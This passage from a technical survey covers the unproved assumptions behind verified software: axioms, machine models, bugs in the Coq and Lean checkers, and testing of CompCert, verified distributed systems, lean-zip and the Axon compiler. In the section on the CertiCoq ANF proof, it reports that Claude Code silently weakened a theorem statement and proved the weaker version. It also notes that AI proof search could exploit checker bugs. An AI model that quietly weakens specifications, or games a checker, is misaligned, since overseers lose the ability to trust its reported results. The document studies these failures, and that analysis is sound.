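Axiom add_spec : forall x y,
  to_Z (add x y) = (to_Z x + to_Z y) mod 2^63.
```

Here `to_Z` converts a machine integer to an unbounded integer. The axiom is the repaired assumption from the doubling proof, with 2⁶³ in place of 256. Similar axioms describe multiplication, shifts and the other operations.

Every tool that runs such a program has to satisfy these axioms, including Coq itself, which sometimes computes with machine integers while checking a proof. If the axioms implied that some operation returns 0 but Coq's evaluator returned 1, Coq would accept both answers, so 0 = 1 would be provable. A mistake in the arithmetic would therefore raise both terms in the bound on the probability of failure, because an assumption about the machine would be false and the checker would accept bad proofs.

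While proving that their WebAssembly code implements the integer operations correctly, Meier and colleagues found a corner case that made `vm_compute`, one of Coq's fast evaluators, unsound, meaning it could help prove a false statement. The same corner case had also led to bugs in CertiCoq's then-unverified implementation of the operations.

They found another mistake in WasmCert-Coq, the definition of WebAssembly that their theorem relies on. WebAssembly shifts a 64-bit number by the requested amount modulo 64, so a shift by 65 places is the same as a shift by one. WasmCert-Coq treated shifts as C does, where the amount must be below a limit. Until someone corrected this, a valid theorem about shifts in WasmCert-Coq could misdescribe how every browser performs them.

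### Turning an assumption about C code into something to prove

Many programs need code from outside Coq, for speed or for input and output. Programmers usually declare the outside function as an axiom and link in an implementation. Dima, who connected Lean to Coq's verified extraction, added arrays and fast large integers this way, implementing the axioms in OCaml. This method doesn't prove that the outside code does what the Coq proofs assume.

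Korkut and colleagues' VeriFFI system requires such a proof for outside code written in C. Their running example reimplements the 63-bit integers. The user declares a type and an addition function as axioms, and also writes a functional model, an ordinary Gallina definition of what the C code should do. In the model, an integer is a natural number below 2⁶³ together with a proof of that bound, and addition is modulo 2⁶³.

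VeriFFI uses the model and the function's Coq type to compute a VST specification for the C function. The specification requires that if the arguments represent x and y in memory, the returned value represents the model's result for x and y. The user then has to prove that the C code meets the specification.

The C code for addition is a single line that returns x + y − 1, where x and y are the stored words. A number n is stored with a tag as 2n + 1, so adding two stored words counts the tag twice, and subtracting 1 corrects this: (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) − 1 = 2(m + n) + 1. For example, 1 and 2 are stored as 3 and 5, and 3 + 5 − 1 is 7, which represents 3. If the sum is too large for a 64-bit word, the processor discards 2⁶⁴, which reduces the represented number by 2⁶³, as the model requires.

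Converting a machine integer into one of Coq's natural numbers takes more work, because the C code allocates one record per unit and a collection may happen halfway through. The code has to register its pointer with the collector beforehand and fetch the updated pointer afterwards. If a programmer forgot this, the program would fail only when memory ran low during the conversion, which tests could easily miss. VeriFFI's specification requires the result to be correct whether or not a collection happens.

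Once the C proof is done, the user can reason about the Coq program as if it called the model. Korkut and colleagues use this to prove that the C addition is associative. Their proof for a function that packs text into bytes is hundreds of lines long. They wrote the C code for mutable arrays but had not finished its proof, and they left both the specification and the proof for input and output to future work. Print Assumptions lists the axiom for a C function whether or not anyone has verified the code, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

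The guarantee is also weaker than the one a Coq programmer starts with. Every Gallina function terminates, but VST proves only that if a C function finishes, its result is right. Korkut and colleagues regard this as unavoidable on real hardware. Ackermann's function, which grows extremely fast, terminates in Coq for all inputs, yet any compiled version will run out of memory on fairly small ones. CertiCoq's developers also had not yet stated a compiler theorem for programs that call foreign functions, so there was no such theorem to combine with the C proofs.

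### A compiler proof written by Claude Code

Many of the gaps in these projects remain for lack of labour. One was the proof of a CertiCoq pass called the ANF transformation, which gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in f y`. Meier and colleagues listed this proof as work in progress, and Paraskevopoulou had tried to write it by hand and set it aside. In February 2026, Paraskevopoulou reported in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written the proof in about 96 hours using Claude Opus 4.6.

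Paraskevopoulou told the agent to adapt the method of a 5,294-line proof for a related pass, which had taken human experts several months. The agent had earlier tried to complete the abandoned proof, but that attempt stalled. The new proof is 7,783 lines long. Paraskevopoulou chose which case to tackle next, explained some of the reasoning in plain language, and changed two proof commands by hand near the end.

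In the most worrying episode, Claude Code weakened a theorem statement without reporting it. For programs that run forever, the human proof had used a step-counting technique that requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source. The ANF transformation breaks this rule, because applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two after the transformation. Claude Code found this counterexample, but it also removed the bound on steps from the statement and proved the weaker version. Coq accepted the proof because the weaker statement was true. The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem.

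The finished theorem covered only programs that terminate. A follow-up essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), reports that AI models later extended it to programs that run forever.

If proofs like this take days instead of months, closing many of the gaps in this section looks practical. Œuf's three unproved facts, the third fact about CertiCoq's collector and the C code for arrays are all formal statements, or close to it, and experts have a good idea how to prove them. Developers could also verify more of the runtime's code, and they would probably find more mistakes in their models, as Meier and colleagues did when they tried to relate Coq's integers to WasmCert-Coq and found an error in how it handled shifts.

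The assumptions about the runtime are unchanged, however. The ANF theorem relates two languages in which variables have values but there is no memory, so it would still be true if CertiCoq's garbage collector were broken. A proof that included the collector would still be about Clight, and a proof about WebAssembly code would still be about WasmCert-Coq. To learn whether a browser's engine matches WasmCert-Coq, someone has to test the engine or write a formal description of it, and that description could be wrong too.

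The essay describes a future in which software users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Users of a program compiled with CertiCoq and CompCert would also have to trust everything from the assembly semantics down to the chip.

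## Audits of the unproved parts: axioms, machine models and proof checkers

Anyone can read the unproved parts of a verified system and look for mistakes. Monniaux and Boulmé did this for CompCert in 2022, examining its axioms, the OCaml code that runs alongside the extracted code, its model of assembly language and the record of past corrections. They also covered two modified versions of the compiler: CompCert-KVX, which they helped to develop for the KVX processor, and CompCert-SSA, which adds optimisations.

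### Three ways an axiom can go wrong

CompCert's developers wrote parts of the compiler directly in OCaml for speed. They declare each of these functions as an axiom in Coq, and the extractor links in the OCaml code, which Coq does not check.

Suppose a developer wants a constant `size` that is below 10, but makes a typing mistake:

```
Axiom size : { n : nat | n < 0 }.
```

The type in braces contains the natural numbers below 0, each paired with a proof that it is below 0. No such numbers exist, so the axiom is contradictory and Coq will accept a proof of any statement from it. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend proving separately that the type has a member, much as ANSSI asks developers to exhibit a trivial model. The number 0 is a member under the intended bound of 10, but the proof is impossible under the mistyped bound, which exposes the mistake.

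Axioms that are harmless alone can also contradict each other. CompCert uses three general logical axioms: excluded middle, functional extensionality (functions that agree on every input are equal) and proof irrelevance (all proofs of a statement are equal). Logicians have shown that these three are consistent together by building a set-theoretic model of Coq's core logic in which they all hold. However, Coq's own library has contained an incorrect specification of a floating-point comparison. The project lists it in *critical-bugs.md*, its record of errors that threaten Coq's soundness.

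An axiom can be consistent and still be false of the OCaml code. With the bound corrected to 10, the developer can still link `size` to 11, and the OCaml compiler accepts it because extraction drops the proof that came with the number. Monniaux and Boulmé give another example, in which a function f is assumed to return at least 3 but the linked code returns 0. A program that tests whether the result is at least 3 then provably returns true, but returns false when run. A program that subtracts 3 from the result would crash, because the extractor turns the supposedly impossible cases 0, 1 and 2 into deliberate failures. Monniaux and Boulmé regard the crash as better than the wrong answer.

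They found no axiom in CompCert that describes what one of the compiler's own OCaml functions does. The ten properties of external functions concern the programs that CompCert compiles. CompCert-KVX has one such axiom, which amounts to trusting OCaml's string equality test, and Coq itself would hardly work if that test were broken.

The remaining way to go wrong needs no false description at all. It is enough that the axiom stands for an OCaml function that changes its answer between calls, like the one that verified extraction's theorem excludes:

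```
(* linked to OCaml code that adds 1 to a counter
   and returns the new total *)
Axiom tick : unit -> nat.
Definition same := Nat.eqb (tick tt) (tick tt).
Theorem same_true : same = true.
```

Here `tt` is a dummy argument and `Nat.eqb` tests whether two numbers are equal. The theorem is easy to prove because every number equals itself. When the program runs, the two calls return different numbers and `same` is false. The mistake is in the type of `tick`, which makes it a function in the mathematical sense.

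OCaml programmers often check whether two values sit at the same memory address, since this is much faster than comparing large structures piece by piece. The check is impure, but this can be hard to see because values at the same address are always equal, so an axiom saying so looks safe. Suppose a program builds the number 1 twice, as x and as y. The address check returns true for x and x, but false for x and y. In Coq, x and y are the same number, so the two checks provably give the same answer.

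CompCert calls several OCaml functions as if they were pure. One is the register allocator, which assigns variables to registers and keeps a few global variables between calls, so running it twice on the same code might give different allocations. This would matter only if CompCert ran it twice and relied on the answers agreeing, which Monniaux and Boulmé think unlikely but cannot exclude. CompCert-KVX has a safer method, which gives a call a special type recording only that it *may* return a certain value, so nobody can prove that two calls agree. CompCert-KVX's developers use this method sparingly because it makes proofs harder and spreads to all the code that makes such calls.

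Coq accepts only functions that terminate, so developers often give a long search a counter, known as fuel, that goes down at each step. In CompCert-SSA, the fuel is an axiomatic natural number linked to an OCaml value that is defined as its own successor and so never runs out, although no natural number is its own successor. Monniaux and Boulmé found this harmless because the extracted code can't distinguish the value from a very large number. It could if it were able to compare addresses, and they give a short program that would then return true despite a proof that it never does.

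### Errors in CompCert's assembly model

The audit found far more problems at the output end of the compiler. CompCert's assembly language includes pseudo-instructions, each of which counts as a single step in the proof. Unverified OCaml code later expands each one into several real instructions, and more unverified code then prints the result as text.

The printing code needs a separate case for every instruction, and some cases were wrong. CompCert printed certain fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and", so a program that should have computed `~(a & b)` computed `a & b`. The assembler accepted the incorrect output because it was still valid assembly. Both errors went unnoticed for some time because compilers rarely select these instructions.

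A more serious error affected the pseudo-instruction that copies a block of memory. Its expansion depends on the block's size and alignment and on which registers hold the two addresses. One test for overlapping registers was incorrect on ARM, AArch64, PowerPC and RISC-V. Programs compiled, assembled and linked without error messages, but the copying code was wrong. According to CompCert's *Release 3.10* (2021), which corrected the error, it occurred when the arguments were stack addresses.

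Other errors had not yet done any damage. An expansion often needs spare registers for intermediate results, and it overwrites ("clobbers") their contents. The Coq model lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction clobbers. The OCaml code that chooses those registers is in a different file, and developers must keep the two consistent by hand. On AArch64, ARM and RISC-V, the lists were incomplete. For example, some pseudo-instructions overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, although the model treated that register as unchanged.

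This was harmless because CompCert's functions save the return address in memory at the start and reload it at the end. But many compilers skip this for functions that call no other function, since nothing should disturb the register. CompCert has this optimisation only on PowerPC, and only in part. If a developer had added it for RISC-V, proving it correct would have required showing that the return address is still in its register when the function ends, which is true in the model. But on a real chip, a function containing one of the faulty pseudo-instructions would jump to the wrong place. Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that the compiler would generate incorrect code "though all proofs would go through".

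A false assumption in a model can therefore be harmless for years and then become dangerous when someone adds a correct proof. Checking that the current compiler produces good code does not rule this out.

The model also leaves out details that matter when code from different compilers is combined. In CompCert a register can contain a 32-bit integer, but a real 64-bit register has another 32 bits. Depending on the platform's conventions, these may be zeros, copies of the sign bit or arbitrary. If CompCert's code assumes zeros and a function from another compiler leaves something else there, the result can be wrong. All parts of the compiler have to follow the same convention, and no proof checks that they do.

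CompCert's developers trust integer division if the processor or a library routine performs it, but if CompCert itself expands the division into simpler instructions, they have to prove the expansion correct. Monniaux and Boulmé defend this seemingly arbitrary distinction by arguing that hardware and established libraries have had a lot of testing, and a new expansion inside CompCert probably has not.

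CompCert's developers have dealt with several of these problems. Besides fixing the memory copy, version 3.10 corrected the RISC-V model to show that some built-in operations overwrite the return-address register. It also moved the translation of bit fields, which pack several small values into one word, from unverified code into the verified part of the compiler. But errors still turn up in the unproved code. Version 3.17, from February 2026, fixed minor mistakes in how the front end evaluates constants and the use of addressing modes that AArch64 does not support.

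New optimisations also increase reliance on old assumptions. In version 3.16, CompCert's developers extended two optimisations to built-in functions and arithmetic helpers that they class as pure. The compiler can now reuse the result of an earlier call or delete a call whose result is unused. If a helper is wrongly classed as pure, a previously harmless mistake could now cause the compiler to generate wrong code.

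### Four axioms about a RISC-V machine

Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube runs a RISC-V program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. It represents each executed instruction as a row of numbers that must satisfy polynomial equations called constraints. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced proofs in Lean that the constraints for 62 instructions enforce the behaviour defined in the official RISC-V model.

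Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, lists the four explicit axioms behind these proofs:

- A channel through which a simulated RISC-V machine can talk to its host computer is switched off. RISC-V does not require this channel, but the official model includes it.
- SP1's own memory-protection feature is switched off. The constraints then force SP1 to check every executed instruction against the loaded program. With the feature on, they don't, so the proofs do not cover that setting.
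- The last two axioms both state that RISC-V's physical memory protection never blocks an access. SP1 always runs in the most privileged mode and never sets up any protected regions.

Gunton has little doubt about the last two. The authors made them axioms because the model's protection check contains a loop that Lean could not evaluate within its limits. But in Gunton's listing, the only condition on the machine's state is that every register has some value, so the axioms don't require the protected regions to be unset. If the official model contains a state in which a region blocks access, the axioms contradict the model, just as an axiom that some natural number is below zero contradicts the definition of the natural numbers.

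The known errors were also outside the list of axioms. After a test suite exposed a bug in SP1's jump instruction JALR, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. The theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares a register with a constant, was vacuous because its assumptions required the same number to be both 0 and 1. The contradiction came from a declaration copied from a neighbouring instruction, which Lean added to the theorem automatically. The specification for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory described loading only one.

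Several other theorems were missing or unfinished. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. Similar errors have been reported outside SP1. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the specification of a verified cryptographic library developed by Cryspen, and one in a correctness proof that the library's documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time.

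### Bugs in the proof checkers

All these audits assumed that the proof assistant checks proofs correctly. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq. As of version 8.20, Coq's record lists about fifty critical bugs fixed since version 8.0 and six still unfixed. The largest group is in the code that evaluates and compares terms. One bug in that group, since fixed, made a fast evaluator confuse the alternatives of a type that had more than 255 of them. *A proof of false in Coq* is a joke package that uses this bug to prove any statement.

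The record also rates many bugs by how easily someone could trigger them by accident. One bug that "could be exploited by mistake" involved universes, the levels into which Coq sorts types to block paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. Coq failed to store some of the required relations between levels in its compiled files. A developer noticed this while running coqchk, Coq's separate checker, on a large library of mathematics. Other bugs require a malicious plug-in or a compiled file altered by hand.

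OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a bug that needs no such tricks. To guarantee termination, Coq requires recursive calls to use smaller arguments. For some groups of functions that call each other but never themselves, its check accepted a growing argument as a shrinking one. This makes it possible to define a number equal to its own successor, like the fuel in CompCert-SSA, but inside the logic, where it can be used to prove any statement. Print Assumptions reports no dependencies. The bug was present from version 8.20 until version 9.2.0. An honest author could in principle write such a definition, but would probably notice that the function runs forever.

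Print Assumptions can also miss an assumption. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how a developer can switch off the universe check inside a module, prove a falsehood there and pass it to another module in a way that loses the record of the switch. The command then reports that the final theorem has no dependencies, but coqchk rejects the file. CompCert's developers have supported rechecking their whole proof with coqchk since 2019.

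Lean had several kernel bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. A bug fixed on 28 July was worse because it also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

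The July bug concerned types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. When one of the original type's arguments did not appear in the auxiliary type, the kernel never checked that argument, and someone could prove a falsehood by putting nonsense there. Lean's ordinary front end does check the argument, so only a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug.

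A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1, revealed the bug. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the bug, and Lean's developers prepared a fix within an hour.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a Lean bug outside the kernel in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug affected a function that extracts part of a string. If the starting position is extremely large, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a proof. Combining the two results proves that an empty string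 equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows immediately from that contradiction.

This is the same failure as the function that should return at least 3 but returns 0, except that it occurs in Lean itself instead of a user's program. The kernel was not at fault. `native_decide` adds an axiom that trusts the compiler, and Lean's command for listing axioms displays it, so a reader who ran that command would have seen that the proof relied on the compiler.

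### Why a second checker helps, and when it may not

Suppose two checkers each accept a given bad proof with probability one in a million. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability one in a trillion. Independence is plausible when different people wrote the checkers and the bad proof arose by accident.

The Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. The forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let through exactly the sort of nonsense the file contained. Nanoda's author had fixed that bug a week before the Lean report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

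A second checker still made cheating harder, because the file needed two separate bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda to pass. But different checkers can share a bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. Coq and coqchk share an unfixed bug in how they handle names.

Lean's developers now run a public collection of such test cases against many checkers. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 programs reject the July proof. The only two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only parses the file. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed another soundness bug that affected comparator users unless they also ran an external checker.

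Monniaux and Boulmé's view that compiler developers won't hit a checker bug without noticing still seems right for proofs people write by hand. It is less reassuring for proofs from an AI system that tries huge numbers of variations until the checker accepts one. Even if the user is honest, such a search can find a bug as easily as a proof. Hulin and Trail of Bits showed that the same models are good at finding the bugs first, but users benefit only if they keep their checkers up to date.

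### What an audit can and cannot show

Reading can reveal errors that have no symptoms. The incomplete register lists never led CompCert to produce wrong code. SP1's constraints for SLTI were right all along, and the intended theorem was easy to prove after the correction. Tests of either system would have passed.

A list of the errors found doesn't show how many remain. Monniaux and Boulmé found no errors in CompCert's verified parts, and none that came from the extractor or from axioms about OCaml code, but they warn against generalizing from one project. They still conclude that researchers pay too much attention to eliminating axioms and the extractor. They think the most useful step for CompCert would be to validate its assembly model and calling conventions against real processors.

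An error in CompCert-KVX shows why reading a machine model carefully is no substitute for testing it on the hardware. The KVX processor has a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. The Coq model, following the processor's documentation, also gave the result as 0. But CompCert counts an address as invalid if it lies outside the program's blocks of memory, while the processor does so only if it lies outside the much larger pages that the operating system has made available. An address just past the end of an array is usually invalid in CompCert but valid on the processor, which returns whatever is stored there. A verified optimisation could therefore have relied on getting 0 when the processor would return something else. The developers changed the result to "undefined", which stands for any value. An auditor comparing the original model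 with the manual could easily have approved it, but a single load from past the end of an array on a real KVX might have exposed the error.

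## Testing verified software on real machines

A test uses the real processor, operating system and libraries, whether or not the proof describes them accurately, so it can reveal false assumptions that nobody thought to question. Some testers run a verified program as a user would and look for crashes and wrong results. Others extract the machine model from the proof, run it alongside the hardware and look for differences in behavior.

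### Random C programs and CompCert

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with random programs from their generator, Csmith. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. This is a form of differential testing, which runs the same inputs through two or more systems that should agree, so nobody has to know the correct checksum in advance. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three or more the majority is usually right.

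The comparison is fair only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. Csmith therefore avoids the standard's 191 kinds of undefined behaviour by analysing each program during generation and adding run-time checks, so its programs should also meet the main condition of CompCert's theorem, that the source program never goes wrong.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. The first wrong code they found from CompCert came from this function:

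```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned 0, which is the result of comparing the two sides as unsigned numbers, where the 32-bit pattern for −1 represents 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's unproved front end. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions.

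Two more bugs came from the machine model. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction that reserves 44,432 bytes of stack by adding −44,432 to a register. The instruction has 16 bits for this number, so the number cannot go below −32,768. CompCert's definition of PowerPC assembly had no such limit, because its developers expected the assembler to catch numbers that were out of range. The assembler did catch them, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

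Yang and colleagues also found a handful of inputs that crashed CompCert itself. They then spent about six CPU-years testing the development version of early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

This result is impressive because Csmith was designed to find errors in the parts of CompCert that have proofs. Its programs pass easily through the front end and stress the optimisations. Developers traced 66 of the reported GCC bugs to a specific part of the compiler, and 49 of those were in the machine-independent optimisations. The corresponding figures were 75 of 159 for LLVM, another widely used compiler, and zero for CompCert.

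However, Csmith did not yet generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursive functions or dynamic memory allocation. No test program could have overflowed the stack the way `depth(10000000)` does, so the six CPU-years barely tested the assumption of unlimited memory. Regehr, one of the testers, later wrote that anyone who wants confidence in CompCert must either check details such as its definitions of C and x86 or use another method, such as differential testing.

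### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent when servers crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Verdi and Chapar are Coq programs extracted to OCaml. IronFleet uses Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and built a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail.

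The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part of a server to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The study found none in the protocols, although it lasted more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol bugs.

Several of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network. Chapar is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that a user who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose client A stores "NA" under one key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may deliver a packet twice. If the packet containing "NA" arrived again, the server applied it again, and client C could then read "Reply" under one key and "NA" under the other. Chapar's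 developers answered that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their semantics hold. That is true of the theorem, but UDP does not have those properties.

Other bugs involved the disk. Verdi saves a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events. It emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. When a server restarted, Verdi also treated any failure to open the snapshot as a missing snapshot. A temporary error, such as having too many files open, could therefore make the server answer as if all its earlier operations had never happened.

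One of the 11 bugs is hard to classify. When a Verdi server falls behind, the leader lists the log entries the other server has missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry. If the other server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader's stack overflowed and it crashed. Another server would then take over as leader and could crash in the same way. The function was OCaml code extracted from verified Coq code and, as with `depth`, the proof was correct but didn't account for finite memory. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug under the shim layer because the false assumption concerned the runtime's stack.

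The specification bugs did not cause wrong results in the existing servers, but they would have let faulty servers pass verification. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to execute the same request twice, which matters if the request is to add 1 to a counter. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still verified. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar, where an assertion could never fail because it repeated the condition that the program had just tested.

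The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which failed to detect the message that the prover had crashed. It then reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program that asserted something false. IronFleet's own package triggered the bug because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. A user who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS was also told that the files had passed. These errors were all outside the code that checks proofs.

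The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is stronger evidence for the proofs if such bugs are common in unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. Most of the others concerned storage and management features that the verified prototypes don't have. Of the 58 reports about protocols, communication, recovery and logging, 12 were protocol bugs. If each of the 11 shim-layer bugs had instead had a 12-in-58 chance of being a protocol bug, the chance of seeing none would have been about 8 per cent. This is a rough guide, since users found the bugs in the unverified systems and researchers found those in the verified ones. It suggests that the proofs helped, but 11 bugs are too few to be sure.

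### lean-zip and the Lean runtime

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean. A group of ten AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. One of its main theorems is that for every array d of less than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

Lean's developers have since presented a version in which the caller chooses the size limit. In both versions, the theorem would also hold if the two functions just copied their input, so it does not show that the library compresses anything. It also does not cover files that `compress` did not produce, including any an attacker made by hand.

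*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post, describes how a Claude agent attacked the library in April 2026. The theorems and documentation had been removed first so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. They targeted six functions of the library, including ZIP extraction, and ran it 105,823,818 times while other tools checked for memory errors.

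The agent found no memory errors in the Lean application code. It found a denial-of-service vulnerability in lean-zip's archive parser and a heap overflow in the Lean runtime that let a program write past the end of the memory it had reserved.

The overflow was in the C++ function that reserves memory for byte arrays. An array of n bytes needs n + 24 bytes, because the runtime puts a 24-byte header in front of the data. The function computed this sum with 64-bit arithmetic and did not check whether it fitted. For the largest possible n, which is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is

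24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23.

The processor drops the 2⁶⁴ and keeps 23. (The 8-bit adder would also return 23 for 24 + 255.) The runtime reserved 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space. A file with more than a few bytes would overwrite whatever came next in memory.

A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to cause the overflow. ZIP files state the compressed size of each item they contain, and lean-zip's archive parser passed this number to the runtime without comparing it with the length of the file. A stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 caused the overflow. A stated size of several exabytes did not wrap round, but it caused the denial of service because the runtime tried to reserve that much memory, failed and ended the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the stated size first. The missing check exposed lean-zip to both faults, but adding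 it would have protected only lean-zip, because any other Lean program that let a user choose how many bytes to read could also trigger the overflow. A five-line example in the post does so without a ZIP file.

The post first describes the code given to the agent as "purely the verified code", but later correctly explains that the archive parser was never verified and had no theorems even in the original library. Some of the 105 million runs exercised this parser, and the post gives no separate count for the proved functions. The reported results are also about crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right bytes back. The absence of memory errors is good evidence for Lean's type system and compiler, but only indirect evidence about the round trip.

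The runtime fix, which the author calls pending, came out within days. According to the release notes for version 4.29.1 (Lean, 2026), dated 14 April, the runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it reserves memory in this way, and the faulty call produces an out-of-memory error. Lean's developers released the same fix for version 4.28 that day.

### Comparing an assembly model with an ARM processor

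Axon is a compiler for a small language resembling Fortran. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote the entire compiler, including the proofs, in Lean in 34 days under human supervision. As with CompCert, the main theorems relate a source program to an assembly program, and an unverified printer turns the assembly program into text for the assembler.

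Axon's model of the ARM processor is about 500 lines long. Claude Code wrote the first version from a single prompt and included only the instructions the compiler uses. Rinard looked through the model and thought it broadly plausible, but did not audit it rigorously.

Ordinary tests had already exposed one false assumption during development. Axon was storing values in register x18, which macOS reserves for its own use. A test program gave a different result from a reference version, and Claude Code added a check that forbids the register's use. Rinard points out that the machine model describes the hardware and not the operating system, so it has no obvious place for such a rule and a proof could easily miss the problem.

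In July 2026, Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested the model directly. The definition in the proofs was a logical statement that Lean could not run, so Claude Code wrote an executable version and proved the two equivalent. A script then repeated these steps:

1. Generate a random sequence of 6 to 32 assembly instructions.
2. Run the sequence in the model.
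3. Print the same sequence as text, assemble it and run it on a Mac's ARM processor from the same starting state.
4. Compare the final contents of the registers.

The script counted a defect if the registers differed, the assembler rejected the text or the model crashed. In the first half hour, 6,760 of 8,200 sequences, or 82 per cent, triggered a defect. Claude Code then made five repairs, and in the next half hour 4,600 new sequences ran without a defect.

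| Instructions | Fault | Repaired part |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a constant | Large negative constants did not fit into the instruction, so the assembler rejected it | Printer |
| Bitwise "and" and "exclusive or" with a constant | The printer always wrote the register w0, whatever the instruction specified | Printer |
| Shifts by more than 63 places | The model crashed or disagreed with the processor, which uses the shift amount modulo 64 | Model |
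| Conditional set, and branch if not zero | The printer always wrote w0 here too | Printer |
| Floating-point comparison | The model compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers | Model and printer |

The shift error closely resembles the one that Meier and colleagues found in the Coq definition of WebAssembly. Comparing that definition with a real engine would also have exposed the error. Monniaux and Boulmé found incomplete register lists in CompCert by reading it, and the same kind of comparison could have exposed them. Testers can also use the method beyond processors, for example to compare an AI agent's runtime with its Coq specification.

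The floating-point error arose because the model compared numbers by comparing their bit patterns as signed integers. A 64-bit floating-point number is stored as a sign bit, then an exponent, then the remaining digits. This comparison works for positive numbers, because larger numbers have larger bit patterns, but for negative numbers the order is reversed. In hexadecimal, −1 is BFF0 followed by zeros, and −2 is C000 followed by zeros. The second pattern is the larger signed integer, so in the model, −2 was greater than −1. The model also treated 0 and −0 as different numbers and gave NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 divided by 0) a place in the order, although NaN is not less than, equal to or greater than anything.

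Axon's proofs had not revealed the mistake because they relied on an axiom that connected floating-point comparison in the source language with comparison in the model, not on the processor. The repair changed the axiom and replaced 24 lines of proof. The wording of the main theorems stayed the same, but they now described a machine that compares negative numbers correctly.

### Why 82 per cent is not a failure rate for compiled programs

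A script, not the compiler, generated the random sequences, and it could combine any instruction with registers and constants that Axon might never use together. It also drew two-thirds of the constants from a list of awkward values, such as the largest and smallest integers and the neighbours of powers of two. A printer that always writes w0 does no harm as long as the compiler only uses w0 in that place. All 24 benchmark programs that guided Axon's development ran correctly by the end, which would be very unlikely if 82 per cent of compiled programs failed.

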